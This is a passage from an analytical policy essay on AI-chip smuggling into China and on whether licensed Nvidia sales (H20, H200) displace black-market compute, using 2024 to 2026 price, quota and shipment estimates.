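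Buyers may also have been rushing to get ahead of new export controls. According to Voice of Nigeria's *Nvidia AI Chips Worth $1B Slip Into China Despite U.S. Ban*, another account of the investigation, the Commerce Department was discussing controls on chip exports to countries such as Thailand that might come as early as September. Thailand and Malaysia were common stops on the way to China. A rush would help to explain the heavy buying from May to July, but the slump needs another explanation, because in mid-July the deadline was still ahead and should have kept sales high.

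The only evidence for the slump is what dealers said. Nvidia had announced the H20's return the week before the article appeared, so they were describing a lull that had lasted only days. A customer who hears that legal chips are coming may put off a purchase to see how many arrive and whether dealers cut their prices. That shows that buyers compare the two markets, but not that they went on to buy H20s instead of B200s.

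Most of them never had the chance, because few H20s followed. In late August, an analyst at the Futurum Group told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia basically could not sell to China. The US government had begun issuing licences by then, but Beijing was discouraging purchases. If the hope of legal chips had caused the lull, the black market should have picked up again once that hope faded. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether it did.

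Later prices, though for a different server, suggest that the supply of smuggled chips affected their price more than whether the H20 was on sale. In late 2025 a smuggled B300 server cost 4 million yuan, only about 13 percent more than the American price of around $500,000, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. That premium was well below the 50 percent that buyers had paid for B200s in July. It was low even though almost no H20s were arriving, so smuggled supply was evidently plentiful, and a lack of legal chips was probably not the main reason buyers turned to smugglers.

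Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 can't settle this question because its model already assumes that the ban affected smuggling. For most of the two years, the model assumes that a dealer's yearly sales were between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For April to July 2025, it raises the upper limit to 40,000 to allow for operations the size of Gate of the Era, which Epoch AI knew about from the Financial Times. Treating the resulting total as confirmation of the newspaper's findings would therefore count the same evidence twice. ChinaTalk also tries to account for the ban in its simulation.

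The newer chips also explain much of the growth that these models show. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but smuggled compute tripled because about half the chips were now from the Blackwell generation. If smugglers had moved the same number of chips as in 2024, the newer mix would still have raised smuggled compute by about 80 percent.

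### How strong was the substitution?

The ban allows a rough estimate of how much demand could have moved to smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that China spent almost $18 billion on H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the ban, or about $3.6 billion a quarter. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million chips over the same period, or about 300,000 a quarter, which is 50 percent more than IFP's count. By comparison, the Financial Times documented $1 billion of smuggling. Epoch AI converts that to about 24,000 chips, 55 percent of them B200s, with a total computing power of 44,000 H100 equivalents.

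| Per quarter | H20s before the ban | Documented smuggling during the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.6 billion | at least $1 billion |
| Chips | 300,000 | 24,000 |
| Arithmetic speed | 45,000 H100e | 44,000 H100e |
| Memory bandwidth, in H20s | 300,000 | about 37,000 |

In the last row, the chips other than B200s are assumed to be half H100s and half H200s. The smuggled chips nearly made up for the missing H20s in arithmetic throughput, but they replaced only about an eighth of the memory bandwidth, which matters more for the work that most H20s did. These figures include all documented smuggling, a good part of which would have happened without the ban, as it did in 2024, but an unknown amount of smuggling went undocumented. One can say only that the known black market replaced a small part of the inference capacity that the ban took away. Most H20 customers appear to have waited, used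 the chips they had, rented chips abroad or bought Chinese ones.

If few H20 customers turned to smugglers when they lost access to the chip, restoring access would have drawn few buyers away from the black market. The dealers' accounts suggest that some customers did switch, and those customers may have responded quickly to news from Washington. But nothing in the 2025 episode points to a large effect, and in 2024 smuggling grew from almost nothing while China imported large numbers of H20s.

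The H800 year is the better evidence that legal sales displace smuggling. There was very little smuggling while Nvidia could legally sell China a chip nearly as good as the best one on the market, and large-scale smuggling appeared within months after those sales ended. Other causes contributed, but it is hard to believe that Chinese companies would have paid smugglers for 140,000 H100s and similar chips in 2024 if Nvidia could still have sold them H800s.

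The evidence therefore suggests that the quality of the legal chip matters more than the number sold. This is a problem for using licences against smuggling, because the chip that seems to have kept the black market small also left the export controls with little effect. The H200 is much closer to the best banned chips than the H20 was, but further behind them than the H800 was in 2023.

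## What happened in 2026, when H200s were licensed but few arrived?

Hardly any H200s reached Chinese buyers in the first half of 2026, and black-market prices soared. So 2026 is mainly evidence about what happens when Washington offers a legal chip that buyers can't get, rather than about whether a good legal chip draws buyers away from smugglers.

### Deliveries

On 12 December 2025, four days after President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, David Sacks said China was rejecting the chip in favour of domestic ones, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported.

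By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but none had shipped, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). The first chips had arrived by July. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, testified on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He had given Congress a confidential list of the licence applications.

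In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The US licences apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. If all ten or so approved buyers had similar allowances, the total would be about a million, matching IFP's estimate of what the January rule could permit.

Deliveries then seem to have picked up. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in late October, before it stopped shipping. If all of them were H200s, that would be between 64,000 and 87,000 chips, depending on the price. The lower figure uses the $300,000 assumed earlier for a licensed eight-chip server, or $37,500 a chip. The higher figure uses Nvidia's list price for China. In January a smuggled eight-chip H200 server cost about $330,000, which Tom's Hardware put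 at 50 percent above that list price, so the list price was about $220,000, or $27,500 a chip. The number of chips could be higher, because part of a server's price goes to the company that builds it.

Licensed sales were no longer trivial that quarter. They came to more than half of the 120,000 H100e smuggled in an average quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. But a revenue figure doesn't show how many of the licensed chips ended up in mainland China, and Beijing wanted most of them to stay out.

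### Why so few arrived

H200 sales to China needed the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. After Trump's announcement, officials in Beijing held an emergency meeting about the chip, and early in 2026 the central government told technology companies to pause purchases, according to Tom's Hardware. Some sources said only university research labs could still buy it. Customs officers held H200s at the border, and nobody could tell buyers when the chips would be released.

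By April both governments had approved exports in principle but still disagreed about the conditions, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. One disagreement was about where the chips would go. The January rule relaxed US policy only for chips shipped directly to China, but Beijing's import licences, as James describes them, required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. A company that obeyed Beijing would have needed a second kind of US licence, which it could expect BIS to refuse.

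Sending the H200s to Hong Kong might satisfy both sides, since it is outside the mainland but US export law treats it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. Hong Kong could hardly take all the chips, though, because a million H200s at up to 700 watts each would need up to 700 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Beijing's main motive was probably to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Chinese government says their processors now match the H20, so refusing the H20 does Chinese developers fairly little harm. No Chinese chip matches the H200, according to Tom's Hardware, and companies want it for training their most advanced models. Approving imports case by case looks like a compromise that gives a few large developers some H200s while leaving Huawei most of the inference market. Huawei launched a new inference chip, the Ascend 950PR, in March. Its output was still limited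 in June, and its software lagged well behind Nvidia's, according to James.

The policy seems to be working from Beijing's point of view. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news article that relays Reuters and the South China Morning Post.

Tom's Hardware raised another possibility in January, that Beijing was holding the chips back to gain something in talks with Trump, who planned to visit in April. That may have played a part, but the restrictions lasted well beyond the spring. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) still described Beijing as hesitant in November and linked its hesitation to the progress of China's own chip industry.

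China can block chips that Washington has licensed, which is a serious difficulty for any plan to reduce smuggling with licences. A legal chip has to be good to replace a smuggled one, but a better chip can also take more business from Huawei, which gives Beijing more reason to keep it out.

### Looking for smuggled H200s

While customs officers were holding the legal H200s in January, resellers received inquiries from companies with an "urgent need" for the chip, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies' other choice was a weaker Chinese chip.

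This is some of the most direct evidence that legal and smuggled chips can be substitutes. In 2025, the legal H20 was very different from the smuggled chips, so it was hard to tell whether the same buyers wanted both. In 2026, the legal and smuggled products were identical. At list price plus the full 25 percent payment to the US government, a licensed server would have cost $275,000, about a sixth less than a smuggled one.

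Still, it is unknown how many of the companies that inquired went on to buy. The border checks also made smuggled H200s riskier to bring in and harder to find. Beijing's action therefore both sent customers to the black market and cut its supply, so the 50 percent markup can't be attributed to the extra customers alone.

### The rise in black-market prices

The B300's price rose more than the H200's. By November 2026, dealers were asking five or six times the American price for a server with eight B300s. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a price of $2.8 million early that month, and later quotes were higher.

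| Date | B300 server in China | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.1 | James |
| September 2026 | 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million) | 2.7 | Caijing |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
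| 26 November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Ferreira |
| 3 December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

The multiples assume a US price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 after that. The April and June figures come from industry sources and chip traders who spoke to Reuters and the Financial Times. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) relays the Financial Times report and dates it to late June. The September figure comes from a single contract for later delivery.

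The last three figures are weaker evidence because they are quoted prices rather than confirmed sales, and a dealer with nothing to sell can quote any price. Resellers in Shenzhen said in early December that they had run out of B300 servers and that buyers who wanted something immediately had to take an H200, H100 or A100.

Rents are a useful check on these quotes. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month in China, so a buyer who had paid 7 million yuan could earn it back in about three years, ignoring electricity and other costs. In late November a single B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States. At that rate, a server with all eight chips rented around the clock would bring in about $42,000 a month and take six years to earn back $3 million. Chinese rents may be higher, but they would have to be about twice as high to match the three-year payback in April.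 Either some buyers value these servers at far more than their rental income or few people are paying such prices. The price increase up to September is much better established than the jump after that.

### Enforcement, demand or missing legal chips?

Under the price-and-quantity test, the rise in price points to enforcement if the quantity smuggled fell, and to demand if it rose.

The flow of restricted chips into China probably shrank in 2026, at least for B300s, but the evidence is thin and nobody has measured by how much. Traders told the Financial Times that investigations in the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia had cut off their usual routes, and the empty shelves in Shenzhen fit that account. C4ADS reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, but the diverted shipments it identified date from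 2023 to 2025, so they can't show whether the flow changed in 2026.

The timing also points to enforcement as a cause of the shortage. Four industry sources told Reuters that the shortage followed the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker. Between late 2025 and April, the price of a B300 server rose 75 percent in China and 10 percent in the United States. A worldwide shortage of chips or memory would have raised prices in both countries, so most of the Chinese increase must have had causes specific to China.

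One such cause was demand. The Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported that their models' token usage in February and March had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Morgan Stanley, which collected these figures, put Chinese models' share of the world's token usage at 32 percent in March 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Processing those tokens requires chips, and the B300 is among the best for inference.

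The price of old chips suggests that demand mattered a lot. According to James, A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June. Many of China's A100s arrived legally before the controls, so a crackdown on smuggling wouldn't have removed them from the market. It could have raised their price indirectly, by sending buyers who couldn't get B300s to older machines. But then one would expect the A100's price to rise by less than the B300's, and instead it tripled while the B300's doubled. Part of the explanation may be that the A100 had been a bargain. In late 2025 it cost about a third as much per H100e as a smuggled B300, and by June about half as much.

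The lack of legal chips can't explain the price rise by itself, because legal chips were just as scarce in late 2025, when smuggled B300s still cost little more than in America. But Reuters' sources said that uncertainty about the H200 had pushed up the price of the B300, and buyers' expectations had changed. Some companies may have put off buying smuggled chips in December because Trump had promised them legal ones, then gone to dealers in the new year when none came. That would have added to a rise that enforcement and demand had already begun.

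The licensed chips Nvidia sold between August and October didn't bring prices down either. Perhaps prices would have risen further without them, or few of them went to companies that would otherwise have bought from smugglers. ByteDance and Tencent, the two buyers James names, are the kind of company that avoids owning smuggled hardware.

The argument for legal sales assumes that buyers can get the chips, so none of this refutes it. Many buyers would probably have switched to licensed H200s if they could, because smuggled B300s, at $3 million a server, cost at least three and a half times as much per H100e. But in 2026 the price of smuggled chips rose several times over while licences for a good legal chip were in force, which shows that issuing licences does not by itself give buyers a substitute.

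### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips legally by renting them abroad, which did not depend on Chinese customs. A data-centre company in Malaysia or Thailand bought the chips lawfully, and its Chinese customers trained or ran models on them over the internet. Stephen Wu, the founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told the news agency AFP that a chip could be in Malaysia's Johor region "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". China Money Network, which carried the AFP report, adds that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of gaining access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

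For a company that wanted to train a large model, renting chips overseas was a better substitute for smuggling than buying H200s. The company could use the B300 itself, with Nvidia's support, without owning any hardware. But it had to send its data abroad and accept that Washington might cut off its access.

Yet smuggling grew quickly in 2024 and 2025 while remote access was legal. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips taken apart overseas and brought into China, though Nvidia called this far-fetched. If the report is right, at least one leading developer preferred smuggled chips to rented ones, or couldn't rent enough. This is some evidence against the conclusion from the H800 year that a good enough legal option keeps the black market small. The legal option probably also has to be plentiful and available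 inside China.

American officials came to see remote access as a gap in the controls rather than a useful alternative to smuggling. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began to map how Chinese companies rented chips abroad. Nvidia acted before the government did. In early November, it told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

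The BIS rule followed in the middle of the month. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls on physical shipments by renting chips in third countries. In remarks to CNBC that Stan quotes, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote access as two forms of the same "indirect access". So within one year Washington licensed H200 sales, which Beijing mostly blocked, and restricted overseas chip rental, which had been working. If these two legal outlets compete with smugglers, the November rule should push some customers towards the black market.

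### The first weeks of the remote access rule

If Chinese companies lose access to chips abroad, demand should move from foreign data centres to chips inside China, raising rents in China and lowering them elsewhere. The first figures are consistent with this. According to 方, the rent for a B300 in China rose by nearly 10 percent between mid-November and early December. In the United States it fell by about 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Chinese rents therefore rose by some 18 percent relative to American ones.

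Chinese rents were already catching up with American ones before the rule. They were lower in 2024, but by June 2026 a Financial Times survey found them at least as high. The American decline is also measured from October, before both the rule and Nvidia's 51 percent requirement, so part of it must have other causes.

Chips are also being resold. Three people told CNBC that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, and two of them said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, the president of the GPU marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule and said one seller had cited the rule as its reason for selling. GPU Mart makes its money from such sales, so Duhamel has an interest in describing a busy market, but the other accounts are consistent with his. Data centres in Asia are also trying to rent spare capacity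 to American customers, and Stan also reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

Some owners of these chips will be tempted to divert them to China, because they may no longer be able to serve the customers they bought them for, and dealers in Shenzhen are asking several times the American price. The new rule partly addresses this. Its licence requirement for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries also covers transfers within them, and the exception for American-owned buyers gives sellers a good reason to look for customers in the United States. The amounts are modest so far. If sellers diverted 4,000 B300s, China would gain about 9,000 H100e, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during an average quarter of 2025.

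The black-market price is a poor guide to the rule's effect. The quote of $2.8 million dates from a week before BIS announced the rule, so most of the autumn increase had already happened. Nvidia's requirement may have contributed to that increase, and traders may have anticipated the rule. The later quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million are 7 to 21 percent higher, but dealers' asking prices can easily differ by that much on the same day.

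By 5 December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Rental prices can react within days because customers and providers agree on new ones all the time, so the widening gap between prices in China and the United States probably shows that the two markets are separating. Smuggling takes longer to respond because a dealer has to find chips, arrange a front company and move the servers, and delivery alone can take weeks.

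Many Chinese tenants have not lost access yet either, because their existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses most of those applications, a much larger group of customers will have to choose between Chinese chips, licensed H200s and smuggled ones. A further rise in black-market prices would then suggest that some had chosen smuggled chips, but it could also mean that investigators had closed more smuggling routes. Researchers would need a better count of the smuggled chips that get through to distinguish between these explanations.

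## Would legal sales add more compute than they take from smugglers?

Licensed sales can draw buyers away from smugglers and still leave China with more compute than before. The effect on China's total is

net change = licensed compute − smuggled compute displaced − domestic compute displaced

Domestic compute displaced means chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies would have made and sold if Nvidia's had not been available. Licensed sales leave China with less compute only if each H100e sold displaces, on average, more than one H100e of smuggled and Chinese chips combined.

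How much smuggled compute a buyer gives up for each H100e of licensed compute depends on what limits its purchases. A company that needs a fixed amount of compute gives up 1 H100e. A company with room for only one more server gives up 2.3, because it installs eight H200s (8 H100e) instead of eight B300s (18.2 H100e). A company with a fixed budget gives up only 0.2, because a smuggled B300 server cost about $3 million in late 2026, enough to buy almost 11 licensed H200 servers (87 H100e) at $275,000 each. Money probably limits more Chinese buyers than floor space does, and dealers can resell some of the smuggled servers that buyers turn down, so the market as a whole is unlikely to give up more than 1 H100e of smuggled compute for each licensed H100e.

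### If China bought the full quota

The January 2026 rule caps China's purchases of each chip at half the volume American customers have bought. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from two million H200s sold worldwide and assumes 85 percent went to the United States, which allows China 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the American share at 75 percent and arrives at 817,000 chips, but allows for up to one million in case sales were higher than the available data show. Each H200 counts as one H100e.

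By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e. If China filled the quota within a year and all smuggling stopped as a result, China would gain 890,000 H100e and lose 480,000. The displacement rate would be 0.54, and it couldn't go higher because no smuggling would be left to displace. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, leaving Chinese chips aside for now.

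| Smuggling in a year without legal sales (H100e) | Smallest possible net gain if China buys 890,000 | Smallest possible net gain if China buys one million |
|---|---|---|
| 189,000 (low end) | 701,000 | 811,000 |
| 480,000 (median) | 410,000 | 520,000 |
| 1,289,000 (high end) | 0 | 0 |

The black market is large enough to cancel out a filled quota only near the high end of the estimates. Even then, about 70 percent of smuggling would have to disappear, and every licensed chip would have to replace an equal amount of smuggled compute. If each unit of licensed compute replaced only 0.2 units of smuggled compute, a filled quota would give China a net gain of 712,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all compute smuggled through 2025.

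The quota is closer to a single allowance than a yearly one, which counts in its favour. It depends on cumulative purchases in the US, which have almost stopped growing because US customers now buy newer chips. If China took two years to use up the quota, and smuggling would otherwise have continued at 480,000 H100e a year, smugglers would have brought in 960,000 H100e over that period. Legal sales could then displace as much compute as they add, but only if they cut smuggling by 93 percent in both years.

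The quota could also be larger. CNAS calculates that it would reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if Washington licensed every type of chip the rule newly allows, including the H100. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to IFP, so they would probably want most of that quota.

### The H20 and the H200s that arrived

The H20 was a much smaller addition, measured by arithmetic performance alone. Epoch AI estimates that China bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of H20s before the April 2025 ban. To avoid a net increase in China's compute, those sales would have had to prevent another 220,000 H100e of smuggling, beyond the roughly 159,000 that smugglers brought in during 2024.

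The H20 ban gives a rough idea of the displacement rate. It removed about 45,000 H100e of H20s a quarter, and documented smuggling in the next three months came to 44,000 H100e. If half of that smuggling happened because of the ban, the rate would be about 0.5. Undocumented deals could push it higher, so one can't rule out that legal H20 sales displaced nearly as much smuggled compute as they added.

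It did not come close on memory bandwidth, where the rate is only about 0.06 under the same assumption. The H20s sold before the ban had a combined bandwidth of roughly 5.9 million terabytes per second. Even if every smuggled chip in Epoch AI's median count through 2025 had been a B200, they would have supplied only 3.7 million. A downgraded chip can thus seem nearly harmless when measured in H100e and still add a great deal to China's inference capacity.

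Licensed deliveries of the H200 have been small. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales were all of Hopper-generation products, the family that includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the $27,000 a chip that IFP says Chinese buyers were offered, that comes to about 89,000 H200s, slightly above the range given earlier. The black market was easily large enough for licensed sales to replace that many smuggled chips, so whether they add compute overall depends entirely on how readily buyers and smugglers respond.

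Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). At $27,000 per chip, the stockpile would cost about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia has recorded in licensed sales, so most of the chips are probably still unsold.

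| Licensed compute | H100e | Net gain at a rate of 0.2 | Net gain at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s sold before the April 2025 ban | 220,000 | 176,000 | 110,000 |
| H200s sold, August to October 2026 | 89,000 | 71,000 | 45,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong, if Beijing let them in | 600,000 | 480,000 | 300,000 |
| The full quota, by CNAS's estimate | 890,000 | 712,000 | 445,000 |

Conditions in late 2026 point towards the lower rate. Even at half the asking price, a smuggled B300 server would sell for nearly three times what it costs in the United States, so few smugglers would stop delivering. In 2024, when the typical premium was about 30 percent, a much smaller price drop could have made some deals unprofitable.

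Demand for legal chips also exceeds supply. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, graphics cards weak enough to comply with the export rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. Companies sometimes order more than they need when they expect only partial delivery, so true demand may be well below three million. Still, buyers with this much unmet demand would probably add most new H200s to what they already use.

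### Would the sales displace Chinese chips?

Supporters of the sales have focused mostly on Huawei rather than smugglers. ITIF argues that every dollar Chinese companies spend on H200s is lost to Chinese chipmakers, while an American ban gives those chipmakers a protected market and a reason to innovate. Developers who stay with Nvidia also keep writing for CUDA, its programming platform, and switching to Huawei's equivalent later is slow and costly. If this is right, an analysis that considers only smuggled chips makes the sales look worse than they are.

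Chinese production in 2026 is too small to change the result for a filled quota. CNAS puts it at 390,000 H200-equivalents, the average of two outside estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while Bloomberg estimates 600,000 of them and 100,000 of a stronger model. Together with the 480,000 H100e of smuggling, that makes 870,000. Even if a filled quota eliminated a year's smuggling and a year's Chinese production, China would still be 20,000 H100e ahead.

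Legal sales would displace far less than a year of Chinese chip production, because Chinese chipmakers can't make enough chips to meet demand. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips to move data quickly, and the United States restricts its export to China. No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, and Huawei has not named the source of the memory it sells under its own name (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, by the end of 2026, but only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 percent at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix (Reuters figures, cited in Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

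Rising prices confirm the shortage. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for its coming Ascend 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Its rival Cambricon had raised prices by 20 to 30 percent. If a chipmaker with more demand than supply loses a customer to Nvidia, it sells the same chip to another buyer. Legal sales may lower its prices, but they hardly reduce the number of chips it makes until memory becomes easier to get.

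The argument is stronger for later years, because lower profits and fewer users could slow Huawei's growth. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese output would double each year from 390,000 H100e, reaching 780,000 in 2027 and 1.56 million in 2028. If H200 sales delayed that growth by one year, China would produce about 1.2 million fewer H100e over the two years, which is more than the whole quota adds. The argument therefore depends on whether legal sales could delay Huawei by a year.

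There are good reasons to doubt that legal Nvidia sales would slow Chinese chipmaking by taking revenue from Huawei. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) attributes the limits on Chinese chipmaking to poor access to foreign manufacturing equipment and memory, and to immature software. At the most advanced process the paper compares, less than half of the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, worked, against 90 percent at the Taiwanese company TSMC. Extra revenue helps with such problems only gradually, and the Chinese state pays for much of the work anyway. In 2024, when roughly a million Nvidia chips entered China legally, Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs and still aimed to double its output the following year.

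Legal sales could harm Huawei most in software. Developers complained that its platform crashed often and lacked good documentation, and Huawei sent engineers to large customers to help them move their code. Customers with plenty of H200s have less reason to tolerate these problems, but many would keep working on Huawei's platform in case the United States bans chip sales again. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, one of three experts writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, expects China to buy American chips now and learn from them so that it can do without them later.

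Beijing also controls which H200s enter China. Officials told companies in July that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference where possible, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. As long as Beijing reserves inference for Chinese chips, H200s will displace few of them, and ITIF's argument will apply mainly to sales that Beijing won't allow.

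### Is a smuggled Blackwell worth more than its speed?

Another reply is that the account treats all H100e alike. Smugglers bring in Nvidia's newest chips, and the H200 is an older design, so Washington might accept a larger total in exchange for fewer Blackwells. The H100e measure already counts a B200 or B300 as 2.3 times as fast, but it leaves out the newer chips' greater memory bandwidth and the B300's particular speed at 4-bit arithmetic.

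Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, roughly half of them Blackwells. If a filled quota ended all of that smuggling, China would break even on compute only if each Blackwell were worth about 5.2 H200s. Measured by total processing performance, a B300 is worth 3.5 H200s and a B200 is worth 2.3, so legal sales would still add more compute than they took from smugglers.

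For the most demanding work, it also matters how the chips are distributed among operators. Smuggled servers reach China in lots of a few to a few hundred and go to many operators, although some large data centres collect them. Licensed chips go by the tens of thousands to a handful of leading developers. Chris McGuire, another of the CFR experts, points out that a company can combine many weaker chips into a data centre that can train the most advanced models. He expected three million H200s to at least triple the compute that China could add in 2026. CNAS estimates that the much smaller quota nearly matches all the compute OpenAI was using in late 2025.

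As CNAS notes, if American compute keeps tripling each year and the quota stays fixed, the American lead will keep widening even if China buys every chip it is allowed. The harm from 890,000 H200s is therefore greatest in the first year or two. That is a reason to sell the chips late and in small numbers, but doing so would draw fewer customers away from smugglers today.

### The effect on American supply

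The US government also cares how much compute American companies have, and how a sale to China affects them depends on whether the chip has already been made. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling them to China would deprive American customers, who had largely switched to Blackwells. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some American buyers might still want these chips at the price China would pay, since US online sellers were charging $30,000 to $34,000 and H200 rental prices rose during 2025.

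New H200 production, by contrast, competes with B200 production for memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3E and a B200 uses eight. If memory suppliers can't increase their output, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s, at least for a time. Each B200 is 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so American buyers lose 1.7 H100e for each one that China gains. This is the maximum loss, because it assumes that memory supply is completely fixed. That was close to true in 2026, when all three major HBM makers had sold out for the year.

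Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s for China between January and early March 2026. At IFP's rate, making them could have deprived American customers of up to 425,000 H100e. In March the company moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, because Chinese approval had not come. That move is direct evidence that the two products compete for the same factories.

Smuggling also uses up this supply, because each B200 smuggled into China is one that a lawful buyer elsewhere did not get. If an H200 from old stock replaced a smuggled B200, China would lose 1.3 H100e and lawful buyers would gain 2.3. If a newly made H200 replaced nothing, China would gain 1 H100e and American buyers would lose as much as 1.7. The case for licensing existing stock is therefore much stronger than the case for licensing new production, but that stock is limited, and most H200s would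 probably fall somewhere between these two extremes.

### What one forecast expected of 2026

In early 2026, Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote two of the smuggling estimates described earlier, forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 percent of it to come from licensed H200s and 25 percent from Huawei chips made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Huawei Ascend chips made abroad illegally through proxies.

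At 2.3 H100e per B300, that comes to about 730,000 H100e: 440,000 from H200s, 180,000 from Huawei and 110,000 from illegal sources. The 110,000 is far below Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025. But Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was only 103,000, so Grunewald may not have been predicting that legal sales would shrink the black market.

Nvidia may have sold 89,000 H200s to China by late October, about a fifth of what he expected, and has since stopped shipping them. If the rest of his forecast was right, H200s made up about 23 percent of China's new compute rather than the 60 percent he forecast. If smuggling instead continued at Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, their share was about 12 percent. His forecast for total new compute may still hold, since even the first case gives about 380,000 H100e, which is within his interval but near the bottom.

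Other analysts now expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That share is hard to reconcile with the figures for 2026. With 89,000 H200s sold, Chinese companies would have had to produce about 800,000 H100 equivalents to reach it, twice CNAS's estimate, even ignoring smuggling. The forecast is more plausible for later years if Nvidia stays out of the market and CXMT solves its memory problems.

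Grunewald mainly misjudged Chinese policy, which could still change. If Beijing released the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, China would gain more H200s at once than he expected for the whole year, and more compute than was probably smuggled in 2025.

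## Do licence conditions keep legally sold chips out of forbidden hands?

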